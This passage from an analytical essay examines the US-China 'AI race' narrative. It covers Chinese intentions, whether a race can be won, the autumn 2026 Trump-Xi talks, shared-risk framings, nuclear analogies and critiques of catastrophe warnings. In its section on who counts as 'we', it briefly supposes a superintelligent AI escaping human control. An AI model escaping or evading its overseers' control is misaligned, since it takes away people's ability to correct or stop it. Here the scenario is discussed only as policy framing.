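The public documents are also limited evidence of what Chinese leaders intend. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer intentions from public messages and successive revisions of rules. American experts in the 1950s inferred Soviet plans from fragments and imagined a missile gap, but an optimist could use similar evidence to underestimate a rival.

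The chip controls make China's intentions even harder to judge. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. Zhipu AI has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. If Ng is right, China's modest AGI effort may partly reflect the controls that Americans adopted for fear of a race. Supporters of the controls could call this a success, but critics could answer that China's emphasis on practical uses predates them. Matt Sheehan says the AI+ Initiative closely matches how the Chinese Communist Party thought about AI six years earlier.

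The race narrative can also become more accurate over time, even if it began as an exaggeration. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, describes a snowball effect in which US controls and Chinese responses escalate each other. It expects a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. An American official who doubts that China was racing in 2017 could still reasonably think it is competing much harder now.

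### Whether anyone can win

Boucher's objection that AI has no single finish line has become stronger as officials have defined victory in different ways. Reaching AGI first would be a kind of finish line, but supplying most of the world's technology would not, because a country can gain market share one year and lose it the next. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese companies as "racing along other axes", such as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in machines. The United States could therefore lead in the most capable models while China led in factory robots, and both could claim to be winning. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, also challenges the idea of a zero-sum contest between two superpowers.

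Others think the finish line is real for the two leading countries. The Austrian international affairs institute oiip describes two competitions. In one, most countries cannot control every part of the technology and can only choose whom to depend on. In the other, between the United States and China, it calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post", with the outcome depending on who has the best models, computing power and talent.

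Much depends on whether a small lead would grow. If AI systems could do most of the work of improving AI, the leading country might make years of progress in months, too fast for its rival to catch up. Some analysts fear that it could then locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that the enemy's nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. A government that thought this even fairly likely would have a strong reason to want the lead, so the worry among American officials is based on more than a slogan.

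Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Spies might also steal the leader's methods, so its advantage might be brief. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts disagree about whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities within reach of more people. In the second case, being first would offer little protection, because the danger would come from many places besides China.

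Even if the race had a finish line, it would be worth winning only if the winner could control the AI it had built. Sheehan and his colleague Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar wrote that they answer "Artificial intelligence is winning" when officials in Washington ask them, as they often do, who is winning.

Countries still face pressure to hurry even though the race has no finish line. Companies in ordinary markets also compete without end, and they can go bankrupt by falling behind. A government that stopped talking about winning might still fear what a stronger rival could do to it next year. But it could no longer argue that a short period of recklessness is acceptable because the contest will soon be over.

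### The talks of autumn 2026

Trump restated the race narrative in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026. He announced that US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He added that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China, according to a Fox News report cited in Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). He also rejected international supervision of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

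Other leaders at the UN described a shared danger. António Guterres, the secretary-general, asked the countries with the most capable AI to open a dialogue, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done when they recognised "the need to manage shared existential risks". The leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China had signed the call, according to *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

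Three days after the speech, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents, which was close to what Guterres had requested. Trump had hosted Xi Jinping that week, and the governments reached the agreement even though, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, so Trump's negotiators were already arranging cooperation when he told the UN about winning.

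The two governments agreed on the same steps without agreeing on what to call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical apart from the name. The White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" and announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue".

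When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The United States had tightened chip export restrictions just before the meeting. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a division much like the one in September.

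The next day, Bessent announced the most specific result, an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said in an interview that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). But Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks, and a week later neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

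Race language and cooperation can evidently coexist, at least when cooperation requires little sacrifice. A communication channel leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like, and neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. The Cold War superpowers likewise signed a test ban while they were still building missiles. A limit on the pace of development would be harder to combine with a promise to win, because the country that believes it is ahead would expect to give up some of its advantage. The same calculation may help explain why Xi is keener on safeguards, since China has more to gain from an agreement that slows the leader.

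Race language also makes it harder to argue for restraint. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in Washington in spring 2026 to call for cooperation, the head of the American Edge Project accused lawmakers like Sanders of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. At a meeting Samm Sacks attended in Shanghai the previous summer, a Chinese participant said the first line of the AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. These are isolated incidents, and the two governments opened talks in spite of them. A president who has promised to beat China may even find it easier to negotiate with Beijing than a senator whom opponents can call naive would.

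It is harder to tell whether the race narrative keeps the talks from going further. Trump gave the UN several other reasons for rejecting controls. He said AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle its growth, and he compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming. A president who believed all this would probably oppose limits on AI even if China had no AI companies. Distrust would also remain a problem without the race narrative. The September announcement did not specify which incidents the two countries would report to each other, and an agreement to slow down would require them to reveal far more.

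## Case study: describing AI as a shared danger

In 2023, two short documents gave the shared-risk framing its best-known wording. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on "giant AI experiments" and warning of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, collected signatures for a statement asking world leaders to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories of the two documents included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the company heads Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

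### What governments did with the 2023 appeals

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war conveys how serious the danger is, but not what to do about it. A pandemic can start anywhere without anyone intending it, so every country has to watch for outbreaks. Nuclear war depends on decisions by a few governments, so agreements among them can remove much of the risk. CAIS did not choose between these approaches or propose a policy, which made its statement easy to sign. The pause letter included a specific request, but the leading companies kept training new models.

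In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the CAIS warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, cite the speech as a sign that stories of catastrophe already influence policy. They also mention that the Commission chose Bengio in 2024 to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that CAIS helped draft SB 1047, the California bill on safety testing.

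These examples show that the warning reached people in power, but not that it changed their decisions. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the speech, and Bengio's scientific reputation made him an obvious candidate anyway. SB 1047 is the most closely connected to the extinction statement, since CAIS worked on both, and the bill referred to AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But campaigners wrote their own concern into that bill, which is different from persuading a government to adopt it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

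Bareis and colleagues also suggest that JD Vance's ties to investors such as Marc Andreessen helped to make existential risk central to American policymaking, but the evidence suggests the opposite. Andreessen's firm paid for a campaign against SB 1047, and Vance told the 2025 AI summit that he had not come to discuss safety. President Biden's 2023 executive order was the American measure that best fitted the extinction statement. O'Sullivan points out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that its strongest obligations applied to companies training the largest models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

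The idea of slowing AI development returned in September 2026. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of alarm a year since the pause letter. Sinha attributes the latest to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to a warning from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, that AI might kill everyone before the decade is over. Days later, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

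The timing suggests that events mattered more than the 2023 letter, though the letter may have made the idea of a pause familiar. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind partly because AI had advanced drastically fast since about the summer. The same events did not persuade President Trump, who blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

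### Too much taken or too little supplied

Some scientists and officials call AI safety a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the phrase fits. Its authors came from institutions including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI and two Chinese universities, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong.

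"Public good" has the economist's meaning here. One person's use of the good must leave no less for others, and nobody can shut others out. Ocean fish don't meet the first condition because every catch leaves fewer, so they are a common good. A satellite network doesn't meet the second because its owner can refuse customers. Eradicating a disease meets both.

Unlike a fishery, which boats can overuse, a public good is at risk of being undersupplied. Suppose that a new safety technique would cost 30 to develop and would be worth 10 to each of ten countries. Together they would gain 100, but any country that paid alone would lose 20, so each waits for another to pay. A limit on use could save Hardin's pasture but would not help here, because the countries need a way to share the cost. If the technique were worth 40 to one of them, that country would pay for it alone and the others would benefit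 for free. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may sometimes be in this position with AI safety, but warn that powers acting alone may also encourage a race.

AI development can involve both problems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing uses up the margin of safety and research restores it. A government could therefore fund research generously and still see the margin shrink if companies sped up. Calling safety a public good draws attention to research and away from the speed of development. That may be part of the term's appeal, since governments find it easier to promise a contribution than to give up a lead in AI.

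A world without AI disasters, the outcome people want from AI safety, passes both tests, but the means of getting there often do not. Chips, research money and skilled researchers are scarce, and those who have them can withhold them. Knowledge is easier to share, but some of it also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can share monitoring tools, safety tests, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms with little of this side effect. They are more doubtful about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and about improvements in reliability. A government that fears a rival's AI more than an accident will not want to give these away.

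Even they have trouble separating safety work from capabilities work. They give interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as an example of work that could enable riskier applications, but later list interpretability tools among those that developers can credibly separate from capabilities. Companies can also exploit this uncertainty by presenting ordinary product improvements as safety work.

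Four documents from 2024 used the phrase "global public good", each for something different:

| Document | Who produced it | What they treat as the public good |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* | Chinese government and academic institutions | The ability to govern AI |
| Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety | AI scientists from China and the West, including Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao | Safety measures and ways to verify them |
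| Manhattan Declaration | 21 researchers and policy specialists | Scientific knowledge about AI |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | A United Nations advisory body | Knowledge, standards and the capacity to use them |

Chinese and Western scientists could both sign a statement that uses such language, which is harder to imagine for one about "winning the race". But because the phrase has four meanings, their agreement may break down when they discuss who pays for what. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that future research examine how far the phrase has driven collective action.

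The label also leaves open who has to take part. One laboratory might discover a better way to verify software and give it to everyone, but common testing standards need contributions from many countries. If a single careless developer can endanger the world, even the least careful country has to join. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that governments act domestically first, as they did with nuclear safety. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station first led to American reforms and later contributed to international standards.

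### Nuclear history for racing and for control

People who use nuclear weapons as an analogy for AI can choose from eighty years of history, and the part they choose largely determines the policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Among the proposals that Hatz describes are these:

| Nuclear precedent | Proposal for AI | Aim |
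|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A government-led programme to build advanced AI | Get there first |
| Postwar plans for international control | An international organisation that controls the most dangerous work | Prevent a race |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An international oversight body | Check compliance |
| Atoms for Peace | Countries regulate their developers, share the benefits and keep chips from states that stay out | Control who can build it |
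| Mutual assured destruction | Threats to disable a rival's AI infrastructure | Deter a bid for dominance |

Altman has used the nuclear analogy to argue for both competition and cooperation. He invoked a Chinese Manhattan Project when he sought government money in 2017, but in 2023 he and his colleagues proposed something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. The deterrence proposal also treats AI as both a contest between countries and a shared danger. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both warned the US government about Chinese AI. Their strategy includes making the United States more competitive.

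Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the race to advanced AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge, a laboratory the original project built. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, his department later posted that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that the United States would win. The department inherited the project's laboratories, so the comparison also supports its claim to a leading role.

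The Manhattan Project can also serve as a warning. An opinion article in Common Dreams points out that the German threat had largely faded while work on the bomb continued, and concludes that outpacing rivals does not bring safety. In November 1945, some of the scientists who built the bomb founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists to press for responsible use of their work. The federation published its own lessons for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

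Gibbons thinks writers have neglected three aspects of the analogy: who gives the orders, how safety works, and what the Manhattan Project comparison implies. She finds the analogy useful on the first, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. In both cases, critics object to leaving so much to one person. But unlike a missile, a released model does harm through other people's misuse, perhaps months later and in ways its makers did not foresee. Nuclear history has no equivalent of giving the public a tool that anyone can use and improve. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is the opposite of what officials usually infer from the Manhattan Project.

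Other critics add that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies build it, and that software would be harder for inspectors to detect than uranium. Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can be useful, because the nuclear age provides concepts for discussing strategy, makes ambitious proposals respectable, and includes failures to learn from.

One such failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Some scholars in Hatz's review conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Amodei's plan, in which democracies agree on limits before they approach authoritarian governments, could provoke the same suspicion in Beijing. This lesson applies even if AI does not technically resemble uranium.

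Hatz's review finds that lessons from nuclear history are useful, but this evidence is limited because the review includes only works that set out to draw such lessons. A scholar who spends months studying the Baruch Plan may learn much more from the comparison than an official who hears "Manhattan Project" in a speech and may conclude only that AI development should move faster. So far, the slogan has had more success in Washington than the IAEA model, since Trump rejected international supervision of AI in September 2026. But Trump also opposed limits for other reasons, and nobody has shown that the slogan changed a budget or a law.

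*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre on international security, proposes comparing the threat from AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the chain of crop failures and other disruptions that could follow a nuclear war. It resembles how disinformation and synthetic media might gradually weaken institutions, and the comparison makes repairing those institutions look as important as preventing one terrible event.

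### Who benefits from warnings of catastrophe

O'Sullivan regards talk of superintelligence as a source of power for the companies that build AI. If their leaders can convince people that a dangerous machine is coming, they can present themselves as the only ones able to make it safe, and ask for huge investments and little regulation. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm already controls. O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI, which talked of saving humanity. In November 2023 its board, whose job was to restrain the company, tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days.

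Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe alarm about AI as a moral panic, in which a society fixes on an exaggerated threat and neglects the real causes of its anxiety. In classic moral panics, politicians and newspapers target a marginal group, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI's makers spread the alarm themselves, because a technology that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable. They think protesters can unwittingly help by attacking "AI" as a single threat, which hides the particular companies and systems responsible for particular harms.

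LaCroix's earlier work with Mohseni was more favourable to alarm, but their model had no penalty for losing credibility. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes what such a penalty might look like. In his view, some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and made a backlash inevitable.

A chief executive might exaggerate the danger of AI out of self-interest, but that doesn't settle whether the danger exists. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) points out that AI may kill everyone even if company heads are trying to fool the public. Researchers who don't run AI companies have given similar warnings. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity did not seem unreasonable, though he added that nobody really knows how to estimate it.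 *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) argues against dismissing people who give such warnings as charlatans, since they include AI pioneers and successful forecasters.

Bareis and colleagues criticize the arguments more directly. In the papers they reviewed, they found bold claims with little support, and authors who assumed that machines would become conscious. This is a fair objection to those papers. But they searched only two databases of academic publications, in September 2024, and they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place elsewhere. The case for extinction risk also does not require machines to be conscious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups to warn of extinction, bases its argument on the goals that a very capable system might pursue.

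Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that warnings of extinction make the public less concerned about present harms, so the claim that such warnings distract from those harms is more plausible for institutions. O'Sullivan says that American, British and European policy has drifted towards speculative risks, but acknowledges that Biden's order also covered civil rights and labour and that the EU's AI Act regulates present harms. The paper also describes the mandate of Britain's AI Security Institute as centred on extreme, hypothetical risks, but Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find that the institute also works on misuse and bias. These governments addressed both speculative risks and present harms, and Trump removed the protections against both when he revoked Biden's order.

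### Who counts as "we"

Saying that AI threatens "all of us" can obscure who creates the risk and who has a say in reducing it. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared texts from three camps. In MIRI's text, everybody loses if a superintelligent system escapes control, and the remedy is a global "off switch". In a text by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms, the losers are communities that already have little power, and these communities should be able to refuse a system altogether. Andreessen's manifesto treats regulation as the danger and entrepreneurs as the people who make everyone better off.

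Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp portrays the future as fixed unless society adopts that camp's remedy, and that this narrows the options governments consider. But they chose only one text for each camp, and they say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. Not everyone who warns of catastrophe fits their description. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

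Blomquist and colleagues see a similar problem with the phrase "global public good". It can suggest that everyone is equally responsible for making the most advanced AI safe, even though a few countries and companies build it. Critics of climate diplomacy have long complained that rich countries caused most of the problem and then wrote rules for everyone. Developing countries may likewise fear that safety requirements will delay their access to AI.

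People can share a danger without having equal duties, so talk of a common "we" misleads only when it replaces distinctions about who must do what. The UN climate convention makes such distinctions through its principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". An AI agreement could put the strictest limits on the few developers working on the most powerful systems and ask much less of everyone else. Biden's executive order on AI did something similar within the United States by setting a threshold of computing power.

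### A position between superintelligence and the status quo

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that both supporters and critics of the industry often start from a mistaken view of AI. They ask whether people take seriously both AI's potential to transform society and the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of large organisations. Many chief executives of AI companies accept the potential and ignore the obstacles. More surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics do the same, and rely mainly on slowing AI's progress to keep people safe. Other critics see the obstacles clearly but want to keep existing professions and institutions as they are.

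Kapoor and colleagues reject both approaches. In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient. They apply the same thinking to risk, treating efforts to make AI systems behave as intended as only one defence among many. They consider society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected defence.

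This position avoids some of the problems with catastrophe stories, because a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal or a machine. It also has its own analogy. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. They also have a stake in the new argument, which they published to announce a research organisation that will work on the approach they call neglected.

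They may also exaggerate their distance from people who want a slowdown. Someone can favour slower progress because hospitals, courts and regulators take years to adapt, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time. The harder disagreement is about how much protection resilience can offer. If AI finds weaknesses in software faster than people can repair them, defenders will need either better tools or more time. Most governments cannot set the pace of AI development in California or Beijing, but they can prepare their own hospitals and power grids without waiting for an agreement.
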